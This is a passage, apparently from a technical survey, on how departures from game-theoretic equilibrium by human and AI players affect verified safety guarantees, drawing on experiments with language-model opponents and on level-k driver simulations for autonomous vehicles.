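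Older experiments had similar results. The economist Christoph March reviewed 90 studies with computer players, all from before ChatGPT, and concluded that people act more selfishly and more rationally when computers are involved, and that they can often exploit the computer players. This failure of assumption 6 helps a proof that models people as selfish and rational, because it brings their behavior closer to the model.

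However, an AI opponent can lead people to choose a dominated strategy. *Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider* (2026) describes experiments based on Newcomb's problem, a puzzle from decision theory. A person can take one box, or take both that box and a guaranteed reward. The box's contents depend on an earlier prediction of the person's choice. Standard game theory treats giving up the reward as a dominated choice because it can't change a prediction already made, although some philosophers defend it.

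In the first experiment, with 200 people, more gave up the guaranteed reward when an AI made the prediction than when a random system did. In a later experiment, people faced the choice five times, and experience corrected their behaviour only when the AI's predictions gave them a reason to doubt it. They gave up the reward less and less often if the AI always predicted that they would take both the box and the reward, but kept giving it up at about the same rate if the AI always predicted that they would take only the box.

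### Cooperation with AI partners

Dvorak, Stumpf and colleagues (2025) ran a large online experiment with several two-player games. When ChatGPT decided in the partner's place, people were less fair, less trusting and less trustworthy, and they cooperated and coordinated less. The researchers released their results in January 2024, so the version of ChatGPT they used is long out of date.

People may cooperate less with machines because they expect machines not to cooperate, or because they care less about them. *Playing Against the Machine* (Anwar and Georgalos, 2026) cites work by Jurgis Karpus and colleagues that supports the second explanation. In one-shot games, people expected an AI partner to be as cooperative as a human one, but they cooperated with it less and felt less guilty about exploiting it. Assumption 5 (correct goals) fails here because a model fitted to games among people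 would include a concern for the other player that people don't extend to machines.

Anwar and Georgalos tested a newer model, GPT-5.2, in a repeated prisoner's dilemma with 234 people at two British universities. Each person played seven matches, and after every round the match had an 80 per cent chance of continuing. Mutual cooperation paid each player 30 points a round and mutual defection 17. A player who defected against a cooperator got 37, and the cooperator got nothing.

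| Partner | Chat | Rounds in which people cooperated |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | None | 49% |
| GPT-5.2 | Before each match | 84% |
| GPT-5.2 | Before every round | 85% |
| Another person | Before every round | About 77% |

When people could chat, they cooperated with the AI at least as much as with another person. The 8-point difference in the AI's favour was only marginally significant and no longer detectable in the last three matches. The comparison is also weaker because the people who chatted with another person were students in Birmingham, while those who chatted with the AI were in Lancaster, and chats with the AI could last three times as long.

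Anwar and Georgalos estimate that, without chat, about 40 per cent of people always defected. The AI nearly always opened by cooperating and then mostly copied the person's last move. Against such a partner, someone who always defects gets 37 points in the first round and 17 in each later round, or 105 in an average match of five rounds, while someone who always cooperates gets 150. Even a completely selfish person should therefore have cooperated, so wrong beliefs about the AI probably explain much of this defection.

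The experiment had no group of people who played each other without chat, so it can't show whether people in such a group would have cooperated more than 49 per cent of the time. Dal Bó and Fréchette's data allow a rough comparison. In games that pass their stricter test, as this one does, 54 to 56 per cent of people cooperated in the first round of their first and seventh matches. Against GPT-5.2 without chat, between 50 and 65 per cent cooperated in the first round. This gives no sign that people cooperate much less with a machine, although the games and participants were different.

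People can also cooperate at similar rates while using different strategies. With chat before every round, the most common strategy against a person was to copy the partner's last move, which fitted 40 per cent of people. Nobody seemed to use that strategy against the AI, where the most common one was to cooperate whatever happened. These estimates are uncertain because the AI rarely defected first, so few people had a defection to respond to. Still, engineers have little evidence that users would punish a misbehaving AI as they punish one another.

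### When only the label changes

AI players usually behave differently from people, so people may respond differently to them because of how they play rather than because they are machines. To isolate the effect of believing that a player is a machine, Godazgar, Mutzner and Yasseri (2026), in *The cost of being seen as AI in group bargaining*, labelled some human players as AI. The 2,234 participants played in groups of three. In each of ten rounds, a group had 12 points to divide, and any two members could agree on a split and leave the third with nothing. Players saw the labels of the other two but did not know their own.

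In groups with both labels, players labelled as AI earned about 18 per cent less than those labelled as human. When players labelled as human faced one opponent with each label, they offered 3.3 points to the "human" and 2.4 to the "AI" in their first proposal of a round. Players labelled as AI were also left out of more agreements, but most of the gap came from smaller shares in the agreements they joined. The gap showed little sign of changing over the ten rounds.

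Standard theory predicts no difference, because the labels changed neither the rules nor the payoffs. The proposers may have expected an AI to accept less, or thought it deserved less. Godazgar and colleagues told some groups that the AI was acting on behalf of a human. If people had made low offers only because they thought no person would lose out, the gap should have shrunk, but it was almost the same. The estimate is too imprecise to rule out a modest effect.

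Other experiments found that labelling a player as a human or an AI made little difference. In *Bounded Normative Equivalence in Human-AI Cooperation* (2026), three people and a computer-controlled player chose how much to contribute to a common fund in each of ten rounds. The experimenters labelled the computer-controlled player as either a human or an AI, and programmed it to contribute everything, nothing or the group's previous average. People's cooperation depended on what the group did and not on the label. The people saw only the group's combined contributions, so they couldn't tell what the player labelled as AI had done.

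*Not Yet* (Dagaev, Ivanov and colleagues, 2026) reports on three tournaments of Colonel Blotto, a game in which two players each divide a fixed budget between several contests, and whoever commits more to a contest wins it. In these tournaments, players divided 100 campaign trips between nine states. About 200 people entered each tournament. The first had only human entries, the second added entries from several language models, and the third had equal numbers of human and AI entries. People hardly changed their strategies from one tournament to the next, and they took all of the top ten places in both tournaments that included AI entries.

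This is weaker evidence that people treat machines and humans alike than it may seem. People submitted their entries for all three tournaments by the same deadline, so they had no results to learn from, and the main prizes were popular science books. Many may have reused an entry to save effort. Each entry also faced hundreds of opponents, so people had little reason to think about any one of them.

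These results suggest that the label matters more when people deal with an identifiable partner than when the machine is one of many anonymous players. This is still a hypothesis, because nobody has yet tested it by changing only the partner's visibility within one game.

### Whether AI systems predict people correctly

In a proof about a system with people and machines as players, assumption 2 (correct beliefs) applies to both. An AI player that expects people to follow the equilibrium may choose badly even if its reasoning is flawless.

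In *Strategizing with AI*, Alekseenko, Dagaev and colleagues (2025) gave five language models 16 versions of the beauty contest that earlier researchers had run with people. Each prompt described the opponents, and each model answered 50 times. The models usually guessed lower than people had. *AI Overestimates How Smart People Are, According to HSE Economists*, HSE University's article about the study, says this is because the models expect too much logic from people, and that they often lose as a result.

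The published averages support this only in part. The target in these games is below the average guess, so a model that predicted people perfectly would also guess below that average. A fairer test is to compare each model's guess with the target in the original experiment, as the table does for the four large-group games with published human averages.

| Opponents | Target | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4o | GPT-4o mini | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Llama 4 Maverick |
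|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students, *p* = 1/2 | 13.5 | 12.7 | 20.4 | 19.6 | 9.2 | 2.0 |
| Students, *p* = 2/3 | 24.5 | 16.2 | 22.0 | 22.2 | 14.9 | 2.8 |
| First-year economics students, *p* = 2/3 | 19.5 | 20.6 | 26.1 | 23.7 | 23.3 | 15.9 |
| Conference audience, *p* = 2/3 | 12.7 | 15.3 | 20.5 | 21.6 | 7.4 | 0.7 |

Eleven of these 20 guesses were too low and nine were too high. Claude Sonnet 4 missed the target by about 3 points on average, and Llama 4 Maverick by about 12. The average human guess missed by about 10, and the four models other than Llama did better than the average person. Llama was also the only model that consistently overestimated people's reasoning.

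In the two-player version, a guess of zero can never lose, but none of the five models' 500 answers gave this as a reason for choosing zero. People often make the same mistake.

These models are now well out of date, and results differ widely between models. In *Game-theory behaviour of large language models*, the AI players reasoned only zero or one step ahead, fewer steps than people usually take. Model size may be one reason results differ. When Alekseenko and colleagues tested older Llama models with *p* = 2/3, the smallest guessed 53 on average and the largest 18. An engineer therefore has to test the particular model used in the system.

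A guess in a beauty contest also measures a model's predictions only indirectly. Manning and Horton (2025), in *General Social Agents*, tested predictions directly. They instructed GPT-4o, another old model, to reason a certain number of steps ahead. They then chose the mix of instructions that best matched people's choices in a game. Players in this game ask for 11 to 20 units of money and earn a bonus for asking for exactly one less than their opponent.

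Manning and Horton used this mix to predict the first choices of 4,500 people in 1,500 new games, drawn at random from more than 880,000. On average, it assigned 1.54 times as much probability to the choices people made as GPT-4o did without the instructions, 1.48 times as much as a cognitive hierarchy model and 1.38 times as much as Nash equilibrium. This is good evidence that a language model can help predict how people play unfamiliar games, but the improvement came from instructions that the researchers had fitted to human data.

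Without that kind of fitting, a model may be a poor substitute for people. *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* (2026) compares several small open models with people who played with either one fixed partner or changing partners. None of the models matched both people's level of cooperation and their response to a change of partners.

### Whether models of people predict AI systems

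An engineer might also want to predict an AI player using a behavioural model fitted to people, such as one of the learning models. In *Discovering Differences in Strategic Behavior between Humans and LLMs*, Wang, Kasenberg and colleagues (2026) tested this kind of transfer with rock-paper-scissors. They took records of 411 people who had each played 300 rounds against one of 15 simple programs, and had four language models play the same programs. The people and the language models never played each other.

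Most of the programs played in patterns that an opponent could exploit, such as usually playing whatever would have beaten the opponent's last move. Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5.1 won more often than people, mainly because they found these patterns sooner. People eventually reached a similar win rate. The fourth model, the smaller GPT OSS 120B, got worse as the game went on.

Wang and colleagues then used an automated search to find, for each kind of player, a short program that predicted the player's next move. The program for people kept track of how often the opponent had made each move. The one for Gemini 2.5 Pro also kept track of which moves the opponent tended to make after which others. Each program predicted its own kind of player best. The program for people was significantly worse at predicting the language models, and the language models' programs were worse at predicting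 people, even after the researchers refitted the parameters.

The loss was moderate, though. According to *Strategic Thinking in LLMs vs. Humans*, a summary of the study, the program for Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.507 when predicting that model's moves, and the program for people scored 0.476. Random guessing would score 0.333, so the program for people achieved about four fifths of the Gemini program's improvement over chance. It captured habits that people and the AI shared, but missed the extra pattern-finding that made the AI harder to beat.

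AI players can differ more from people in other games. Dal Bó and Fréchette found that people cooperate much more in a repeated prisoner's dilemma when another round is more likely. Anwar and Georgalos cite studies in which this probability made little difference to how much GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 cooperated. Both models are long out of date, but the results show that a feature of the game that strongly affects people can have little effect on an AI player.

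### What carries over to systems with AI players

Most people can respond well to behaviour they know, and this is the finding that carries over best to machines. It applies if the machine's program is fixed and its users understand it. But 13 of Barak and Costa-Gomes's 72 students failed in a task even though they had a calculator and nothing to predict, so an engineer can't treat assumption 1 as exact.

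Estimates of what people believe about other human players are a poor guide to what they believe about machines. Some people expect more reasoning from a machine than from a person, and in the repeated prisoner's dilemma many seem to have expected less cooperation from the machine than they got. These expectations may also change quickly. The students' guesses in April 2024 reflected their view of chatbots then, and people who have since used better models at work may expect something different.

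Measures of generosity and cooperation between people are no safer to apply to play against machines, because the effect of a machine partner depends on the setting. This effect was negative in the bargaining experiment, close to zero in the common-fund experiment and possibly positive when people could chat, so an engineer can't correct for it by subtracting a fixed amount from the human figures.

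The engineer can test the AI system directly to learn how it plays, without any data about people. It can easily be run through thousands of games, including rare situations that would be hard to stage with human participants. The engineer then has to test people with that system, and with its label visible if users will see one. Having half the participants play the machine first and half play other people first would avoid the order problem in Barak and Costa-Gomes's experiment. The trial would have to be repeated after a major update, because a new model may play differently and people may expect it to.

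## How departures from equilibrium change a verified guarantee

Rational verification checks whether a property holds in every equilibrium. If people play something else, a property proved this way may still hold, hold in a weaker form, or fail, depending on how people depart from equilibrium and what the property requires. Each of the first three examples below starts from a property that holds in every equilibrium and then changes the players.

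### People who stop after a few steps

Suppose a system is safe only if every guess in a *p* = 2/3 guessing game is at most 10. In equilibrium everyone guesses zero, so the system passes. Level-3 players guess 14.8 and level-4 players 9.9, so among level-*k* players the system is safe only if everyone is at level 4 or above.

Requiring every player to guess below 10 is very demanding. In Nagel's groups with *p* below 1, about 6 per cent of first guesses were that low. If three people guess independently, each with a 6 per cent chance of guessing below 10, all three will do so about once in 4,600 games.

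An engineer who doesn't want to assume that people start their reasoning from 50 can eliminate dominated guesses instead. The upper limit on guesses falls below 10 after six rounds of elimination, but this requires players to be rational and to hold five layers of belief about one another's rationality. In Kneeland's ring games, only 22 per cent of people showed at least three layers.

The engineer can also prove a weaker property. "Every guess is at most 67" requires only that people avoid dominated guesses, and "every guess is at most 45" also requires them to believe that others avoid dominated guesses. Another option is to redesign the system to depend on the average choice instead of the worst one, so that a few people who reason less than the rest do much less damage. If nine people guess at most 10 and a tenth guesses 100, the original property is false, but the average is still at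 most 19.

### People who make mistakes

Suppose an operator gains 1 by obeying an alert and 0 by ignoring it. Obeying is the only best response, so "no alert is ever ignored" holds in equilibrium. If the operator instead follows the logit formula with precision λ, the chance of ignoring an alert is 1/(1 + e^λ). The table assumes that mistakes are independent.

| Precision | Ignores a given alert | Ignores at least one of 10 | Ignores at least one of 1,000 |
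|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 11.9% | 72% | Almost 100% |
| 5 | 0.67% | 6.5% | 99.9% |
| 10 | 0.0045% | 0.045% | 4.4% |

At any fixed, finite precision, an operator who faces an unlimited run of alerts will ignore at least one with probability 1. A guarantee that the operator never ignores an alert therefore has to become a bound over a stated number of alerts, such as "the chance of an ignored alert in the next 1,000 is below 5 per cent", which holds at precision 10.

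Under the logit formula, a small rise in precision greatly changes this bound. Keeping the chance of ignoring any of ten alerts below 1 per cent takes a precision of about 6.9, and each tenfold increase in the number of alerts raises the required precision by only 2.3. But Hoelzemann and colleagues found that people make more extremely large errors than the formula predicts, so an engineer can't safely extend it to very rare mistakes. Direct testing is also hard, because the engineer would have to watch about 300,000 alerts without seeing a miss to be 95 per cent confident that operators ignore fewer than 1 in 100,000.

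Very little of the guarantee remains without the logit formula. Regular quantal response equilibrium requires only that people choose the better option more often than the worse one, so an operator who ignores 49 per cent of alerts satisfies its conditions.

The assumption that mistakes are independent is easier to give up. A tired operator may miss several alerts in a row, which makes the figures for ten and 1,000 alerts wrong. But the chance of missing at least one alert can't exceed the sum of the chances of missing each one, no matter how the mistakes are related. At precision 5, this gives a limit of 6.7 per cent for ten alerts, slightly above the 6.5 per cent in the table.

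As in the matrix games, the bound also depends on how the engineer scales the payoffs. If obeying is worth 10 instead of 1, the equilibrium stays the same, but with precision 2 the predicted chance of ignoring an alert falls from 11.9 per cent to about 2 in a billion, even though the operator has not changed.

### People who accept small losses

For games that have no exact equilibrium, Brice uses epsilon-equilibrium, in which nobody can gain more than epsilon by deviating. It is also useful where exact equilibria exist, because people may not bother to pursue a small gain.

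In the four-move centipede game, "Red takes at move 1" is true in every exact Nash equilibrium. Suppose instead that Red passes, planning to take at move 3, and Blue takes at move 2. Blue can't do better, but Red gets $0.20 and could have had $0.40 by taking at move 1, so these strategies form an epsilon-equilibrium if epsilon is at least $0.20. The table shows the smallest epsilon that allows each outcome if players don't randomise.

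| Outcome | Who could have done better | Smallest epsilon |
|---|---|---|
| Red takes at move 1 | Nobody | 0 |
| Blue takes at move 2 | Red | $0.20 |
| Red takes at move 3 | Blue | $0.40 |
| Blue takes at move 4 | Red | $0.80 |
| Nobody takes | Blue | $1.60 |

The property still holds below 20 cents. Mailath, Postlewaite and Samuelson (2002), in *Contemporaneous Perfect Epsilon-Equilibria*, prove a general result of this kind for finite games. If epsilon is small enough and players don't randomise, the strategies that are within epsilon of optimal after every history are exactly the subgame-perfect equilibria.

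If players can randomise, much smaller losses are enough to break the guarantee. Suppose Blue passes at move 2 one time in seven, which costs Blue about 6 cents on average. Red then earns as much on average by passing at move 1 as by taking, so Red can pass every time without losing anything. With an epsilon of 6 cents, the property "Red always takes at move 1" may therefore fail every time the game is played.

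In *Measuring Players' Losses in Experimental Games* (1997), Fudenberg and Levine found that players lost an average of $0.03 to $0.64 each by not playing a best response, in experiments with stakes between $2 and $30. Losses this small implied a narrow range of outcomes in only one of the three experiments. People can therefore lose little money by failing to best-respond and still behave very differently from what a proof assumes.

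Checking every epsilon-equilibrium also gives some protection against errors in the goals written into the model (assumption 5). Mailath and colleagues show that if the real payoffs are within epsilon/2 of the modelled ones, every Nash equilibrium of the real game is an epsilon-equilibrium of the model. In the centipede game, suppose Red values taking at move 1 at 10 cents less than the money Red receives, and values Blue taking at move 2 at 10 cents more. Both outcomes are then worth $0.30 to Red, and passing is part of an exact equilibrium of the real game.

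The engineer also has to decide when to measure the loss. In one of Mailath and colleagues' examples, two players repeat a prisoner's dilemma a known number of times, and defecting in the last round gains a player 1 point. If the player discounts the future by 5 per cent a round and the last round is 100 rounds away, that gain is worth 0.006 points at the start. Cooperating to the end is therefore nearly optimal when measured at the start, but it loses a full point when measured in the last round. For people who decide as they go, it is more realistic to measure the loss at the time of each decision.

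An epsilon-equilibrium can't replace a model of noise. Ignoring the alert in the previous example lowers the operator's payoff by 1. If epsilon is 0.5 and the operator doesn't randomise, the check still proves that the operator obeys every alert, although an operator with precision 2 ignores 12 per cent of them. The check allows for mistakes that lower the payoff slightly, however common they are, but leaves out mistakes that lower it a lot and that people make only occasionally.

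### Ruling out only dominated strategies

A verifier can start from a weaker assumption about people, such as that they avoid dominated strategies, instead of adding errors to an equilibrium. Verification researchers call strategies that aren't dominated admissible. *Admissibility in Quantitative Graph Games* (2016) gives a way to check whether a property holds in every outcome that can occur when all players use admissible strategies. People don't need any beliefs about one another, correct or not, to avoid dominated strategies.

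The check also avoids passing a system just because there is no equilibrium to test. *Admissibility in Concurrent Games* (2017) proves that every player in the games it studies has at least one admissible strategy, so there is always some behaviour to check.

An engineer who assumes only that agents avoid dominated strategies can prove less. *Rational Capability in Concurrent Games* (Li, Lorini and Mittelmann, 2025) gives the example of two vehicles at a crossing. Each can move or wait, and they collide if both move at the same time. Each vehicle's first priority is to avoid a collision, and its second is to get across. Moving is not dominated, because it is the better choice if the other vehicle waits. Both vehicles may therefore move at once, so the engineer can't prove that they never collide.

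The guarantee also depends on the definition of "dominated". Li and colleagues count a strategy as dominated only if another one is strictly better whatever the other players do, which is stricter than the definition in the first section. In the entry game, fighting is not dominated in their sense, because it gives the same payoff as acquiescing if the entrant stays out. An engineer who uses their definition rules out fewer strategies and so has to allow for more behaviour.

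Their logic also differs from the 2016 check because it tests whether a group has undominated strategies that guarantee a property whatever everyone outside the group does. One vehicle can wait to guarantee that it avoids a collision at the first step, but it can't guarantee that it will ever get across. To know whether a system is safe with its users, an engineer has to check everything those users might reasonably do, not only whether they have a safe option. The method of Li and colleagues takes polynomial time when players care only about the next state, and exponential time in general.

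Repeating the elimination makes the assumption much stronger. *The Complexity of Admissibility in Omega-Regular Games* (2013) gives a method that removes dominated strategies, then removes those that have become dominated, and so on. Checking a temporal-logic formula this way is no harder, in the usual classification of problems, than ordinary model checking. In the centipede game, however, the process goes as follows:

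1. Blue's plan never to take is dominated by taking at move 4.
2. With that plan gone, Red's plan never to take is dominated by taking at move 3.
3. Blue's plan to wait until move 4 is then dominated by taking at move 2.
4. Red's plan to wait until move 3 is then dominated by taking at move 1.

This is backward induction again, and it makes the same wrong prediction. One round of elimination removes only Blue's plan never to take, and the game can still end at any of the four moves.

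Even a single round is not completely safe, since 7 per cent of people failed Kneeland's basic test of rationality. Also, a strategy that is dominated in money may not be dominated once the player's other preferences are counted. In *Epistemic Experiments*, Paul Healy finds that some players have non-selfish preferences, and a Blue player who wants to reward Red may have good reason to pass at move 4 of the centipede game.

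### Different beliefs about who is rational

In many situations, some people trust each other's reasoning and others don't. These situations fall between players only avoiding dominated strategies and players having common knowledge of rationality. *Uncommon Belief in Rationality* (Shi and Naumov, 2024) represents these beliefs as a graph. An arrow from Anna to Ben means that Anna believes Ben is rational, and a path of several arrows represents a belief about a belief. A rational player avoids strictly dominated strategies, while an irrational one may play any strategy.

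One example is a guessing game in which three players each choose a whole number from 1 to 10 and try to be closest to two thirds of the average of the other two players' numbers. If everyone is rational and this is common belief, the highest possible choice falls from 10 to 7, 5, 3, 2 and finally 1.

Suppose instead that Carla is irrational, while Anna and Ben are rational and have common belief in each other's rationality. Anna and Ben can first rule out numbers above 7 for themselves, but Anna must allow for Carla choosing 10. Ben's and Carla's numbers therefore average at most 8.5, and two thirds of that is 5.7, so Anna can rule out numbers above 6. One more step lowers the limit to 5, where it stays. One irrational player thus raises the limit for the two rational players from 1 to 5.

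If Carla is rational and knows that the others underestimate her, she can rule out numbers above 3, but the others can still rule out only numbers above 5. An engineer could prove that nobody chooses more than 5, but not that everybody chooses 1.

The method can represent the step-by-step reasoning of the cognitive hierarchy model, but it gives only the choices people might make, not how often they make them. Its main drawback is that the engineer has to find out what each person believes about every other person's rationality, including what each believes about the others' beliefs. This may be possible for a small crew who work together, but hardly for drivers on a public road. The method also covers only finite games in which each player chooses once.

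### A set of plausible behaviours

Another approach lets the engineer specify what people might do. In *Model Checking Rational Play*, Jamroga and Bulling add a set of plausible strategies to a logic for reasoning about what groups can achieve. The set can contain the Nash equilibria, the undominated strategies or any other combinations of strategies that the engineer can describe. The logic also distinguishes what is plausible from what is physically possible. In one example, it is plausible that an emergency door will always stay closed, but the guard can still open it.

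This flexibility lets an engineer use experimental results directly. For a centipede-like system, the set could include passing at the first three moves, and the proof wouldn't depend on whether people pass because of altruism, noise or limited reasoning.

Jamroga and Bulling consider only strategies without randomisation or memory, in which each person's action depends only on the current state. Such a model cannot represent a person who ignores alerts after several false alarms unless the engineer includes the number of false alarms in the state. Even with this restriction, the checking problem is harder than ordinary model checking for the same logic. It belongs to the complexity class Δ₃ᴾ, which is still well below the worst-case complexity of the Nash equilibrium checks in EVE.

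A set also has to include or exclude each behaviour completely. If the set includes ignoring an alert, the engineer can't prove that operators obey every alert. If the set excludes it, the proof succeeds but doesn't apply to the operator who ignores 12 per cent of alerts. The engineer would have to estimate how often people do something outside the set, and the result would then be a probability, as in the example of the alerts.

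### Every precision above a floor

An engineer who uses the logit formula but doesn't know people's exact precision could check the guarantee for every precision at or above some minimum. For the alerts, checking the minimum is enough because higher precision always means fewer mistakes. If the precision is at least 5, the operator ignores at most 0.67 per cent of alerts.

In a game with several people, the worst case may be higher than the floor. The table shows how often Red passes at move 1 of the four-move centipede game under the sequential version of quantal response equilibrium, with payoffs in dollars.

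| Precision | Red passes at move 1 |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50% |
| 1 | 70% |
| 2 | 76% |
| 5 | 51% |
| 10 | 15% |

Suppose the system is safe if Red passes no more than 75 per cent of the time. The system meets this requirement at precision 1 but not at precision 2. Red passes more often when both players become slightly more precise, because Red responds better to the chance that Blue will pass. The engineer therefore has to search the whole range of precision values. If a game has several quantal response equilibria at the same precision, the engineer also has to check each of them.

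The predicted share of Reds who pass at move 1 does not rise much above 76 per cent at any precision, so an upper bound of 80 per cent would be verified whatever the floor on precision. In McKelvey and Palfrey's experiment, however, 93 per cent of Reds passed at that move. Checking a wide range of precisions protects against a wrong estimate of how noisy people's choices are, but not against a model that leaves out some of their reasons for passing.

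### What verification researchers mean by bounded rationality

When papers on verification give results for players with "bounded rationality", the term often means something different from what the experiments measure. *Bounded Rationality in Concurrent Parity Games* (Chatterjee, 2011) studies a controller that plays against an opponent for an unlimited number of rounds. In some of these games, the best strategies need unlimited memory and infinitely precise probabilities, which no real controller can have. Chatterjee therefore limits how much of the past the controller can remember and how finely it can set its probabilities.

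If the controller's probabilities have only finite precision, memory doesn't help it. A controller that looks only at the current state and chooses with equal probability among some of its actions can win with certainty wherever any finite-precision controller can. This result is useful to someone building the controller, but it doesn't model human error, because the controller still plays as well as its limits allow and the opponent may do anything. "Precision" here means how finely the controller can set its probabilities, not λ.

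Obeying every alert takes no memory or randomisation, so an operator with limits of Chatterjee's kind can do it, but an operator with a finite λ will eventually miss one.

### When noisy players are easier to compute

More realistic models of people can make equilibria easier to compute. Finding a Nash equilibrium is hard even for two players with a payoff table, in the sense that a fast general method would also solve a class of problems that researchers believe to be hard. Mazumdar, Panaganti and Shi (2024) show in *Tractable Equilibrium Computation in Markov Games through Risk Aversion* that finding an equilibrium can become easier if the players are both noisy and averse to risk.

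In this model, players dislike uncertainty from their opponents' choices but don't mind their own randomisation. A risk-averse player behaves as if an imaginary adversary could shift the opponents' probabilities in the direction worst for the player, but is penalised for moving them too far. The more risk-averse the player is, the smaller the penalty. Players also choose noisily, as in quantal response.

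With two players, simple learning rules find an equilibrium efficiently if *n*₁*n*₂ ≥ *r*₁*r*₂ and the penalties are jointly convex. Each player's *n* is their noise level, and *r* is a number that depends on their attitude to risk and is smaller for more risk-averse players. More noise and more risk aversion therefore both make the inequality easier to satisfy. Under these learning rules, each player adjusts over time until no fixed choice would have done noticeably better on average.

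The condition doesn't involve the payoffs, so checking it once for a population is enough for any game. But for noisy players who are not risk-averse, the noise needed for efficient computation depends on the game. Mazumdar and colleagues extend the result to more players and to games with a fixed number of steps, in which the state changes as people act.

They also found values that satisfy the condition and reproduce average play in 13 two-player laboratory games to within 1 per cent. The condition therefore allows realistic behaviour. But the close fit is weak evidence that people think as the model describes, because the model has two adjustable numbers for each player, and in games with two options there is only one average per player to match.

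For verification, the larger limitation is that the method finds one equilibrium when there may be others. If the system is unsafe in that equilibrium, the engineer can reject the program, but if it is safe there, it may still be unsafe in another. The theorem doesn't guarantee that there is only one equilibrium. Mazumdar and colleagues expect that such a guarantee would follow from known results about related games, and an engineer would then need to check only the equilibrium the method finds.

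## Behavioural models of people tried in safety analysis

Researchers have used behavioural models of people instead of equilibrium players to test self-driving cars and plan security patrols. Their evidence comes from simulation, where they run the model many times and count what goes wrong, from statistical validation, where they compare the model with what people did, and from proof. A proof covers all behaviour that fits its assumptions, including behaviour that never came up in a simulation. But even a correct proof or a large simulation can be wrong about real people, so an engineer also needs to know whether anyone has compared the model with people in the situation where it will be used.

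### Level-k drivers on a highway

Showing that a self-driving car is twice as good as human drivers would take about 6.62 billion kilometres of test driving, according to an estimate cited in *The Application of Driver Models in the Safety Assessment of Autonomous Vehicles* (Wang, Guo and colleagues, 2023). Engineers therefore want to do much of the testing in simulated traffic, which requires a model of the other drivers.

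*Game-Theoretic Modeling of Driver and Vehicle Interactions for Verification and Validation* (Li, Oyler and colleagues, 2016) uses the level-k model to simulate drivers on a three-lane highway. The simulated drivers know only the rough distance to the nearest cars and whether those cars are getting closer. They can hold their speed, speed up or brake (gently or hard), or change lane.

- **Level 0** brakes if the car ahead is close and not pulling away, or at a medium distance and getting closer. Otherwise it keeps its speed. It never changes lane.
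- **Level 1** learns by trial and error in traffic where every other car is at level 0. The training rewards speed, a comfortable gap and little effort, but it penalises breaking a safety constraint far more heavily than anything else.
- **Level 2** learns in the same way in level-1 traffic.

Li and colleagues stopped at level 2 because laboratory experiments had rarely found level-3 players. The trained drivers only approximate a best response. The learning method may settle on a strategy that no small change can improve, though a larger change might, and drivers fall back on the level-0 rule in situations that rarely came up in training.

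Li and colleagues tested each driver in 10,000 simulations of 200 seconds each for every number of cars on the road. They counted the runs in which another car entered a 6-by-2-metre safety zone around the test car. Level-2 cars in level-1 traffic had more of these violations than level-1 cars in level-0 traffic. They suggest this may be because level-1 traffic is much harder to predict, since its drivers change lanes and level-0 drivers don't. The traffic changed along with the driver, so the comparison doesn't show that reasoning further makes a driver less safe. Testing both drivers in the same traffic would separate the two effects.

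An engineer can test a self-driving car's controller by putting it in this traffic. Li and colleagues tested two controllers this way. The first compared 49 two-step plans, assuming that other cars would keep their speed and lane. The second planned for the worst response by the two cars behind it. Neither had any violations in level-0 traffic.

Both controllers had many violations when 10 per cent of the other drivers were at level 0, 60 per cent at level 1 and 30 per cent at level 2. With 20 cars on the road, the controller that compared plans had a violation in 31.8 per cent of runs. Adjusting two of its settings lowered the rate to 27.5 per cent. Many violations happened when two cars moved into the same lane at once. A controller tested only against the simplest drivers would therefore have looked much safer than it was.

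These results are all from simulation. The mix of levels came from a laboratory study of coordination games, and Li and colleagues did not compare their simulated drivers with real ones. The violation rates are therefore useful for finding weaknesses in a controller, but they don't estimate how often violations would occur on a real road.

Simulation also gives weaker assurance than proof about the modelled drivers themselves because, as with the alerts in the previous section, runs without a violation can't rule out rare failures. If 10,000 runs produced no violations, the upper limit on the violation rate, at 95 per cent confidence, would still be one in every 185 hours of simulated driving.

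### Level-k drivers at junctions

*Game-theoretic Modeling of Traffic in Unsignalized Intersection Network for Autonomous Vehicle Control* (Tian, Li and colleagues, 2019) applied the same idea to junctions without traffic lights. Its level-0 driver plans as if all the other cars were standing still, and so drives aggressively. A level-1 driver expects this and gives way. A level-2 driver expects others to give way and goes first. The level-0 driver in the highway model was cautious, which shows how much the model depends on the choice of level-0 rule.

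When a level-1 car meets a level-2 car, they usually resolve the conflict. But two level-1 cars may each wait for the other, and two level-2 cars may both go and collide. The level-2 drivers are responding sensibly to a false belief, so assumption 2 (correct beliefs) fails. An engineer who checked only equilibria in which one car waits and the other goes would miss these collisions.

Tian and colleagues compared their model with recorded traffic at a T-junction. When they started simulated cars in the same positions as the cars in two recorded scenes, the simulated scenes developed much like the real ones. They also compared average speeds in 2,000 simulated runs with those in 56 recorded scenarios. Average speed varied with the number of cars in a similar way in both, but the simulated cars were slower, partly because the model limited them to 5 metres per second.

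This is some statistical validation but weak evidence about safety. With only two scenes, a suitable choice of levels could produce a close match. Average speed is also a poor measure of how often two drivers both decide to go, which causes the collisions in the model.

The simulations are more useful for finding controller settings that work with different kinds of drivers. Tian and colleagues tested a simple controller that gives way to any car on a conflicting path within a set distance, running it 2,000 times at each distance in a simulated part of Los Angeles with 15 other cars. Distances of 6 to 7.5 metres worked well in level-1 traffic, where the other cars gave way, but caused many collisions when some or all of the other drivers were at level 2. Distances of 11.5 to 13 metres worked well in level-1, level-2 and mixed traffic. An engineer who chose a distance in that range would have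 less need to know the true mix of drivers.

At larger distances, the car often waited so long that it got stuck. Giving way was not always safer. In one run, the controller stopped the car in a roundabout for another that was still some way off, and a level-2 driver, expecting it to keep going, hit it.

A more sophisticated controller estimated each driver's level from their recent actions and planned accordingly. It did better than the simple one, but the test favoured it because every other driver followed one of the two models it was choosing between, whereas real drivers may follow neither.

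### Drivers who choose noisily

*EvoQRE* (Pham, Tran and colleagues, 2026) instead used quantal response, so simulated drivers usually choose better actions but sometimes choose worse ones. The paper compared its simulator, also called EvoQRE, with others on recorded traffic from the Waymo Open Motion Dataset, focusing on highly interactive scenes. Each simulated run lasted eight seconds.

The table shows how well four of the simulators predicted what drivers did. A score one bit lower means that the model gave the recorded actions twice the probability.

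| How the simulator models drivers | Prediction error, in bits per action | Collision rate |
|---|---|---|
| Perfectly rational players in a coordinated equilibrium | 3.44 | 1.1% |
| Level-k reasoning | 2.94 | 1.4% |
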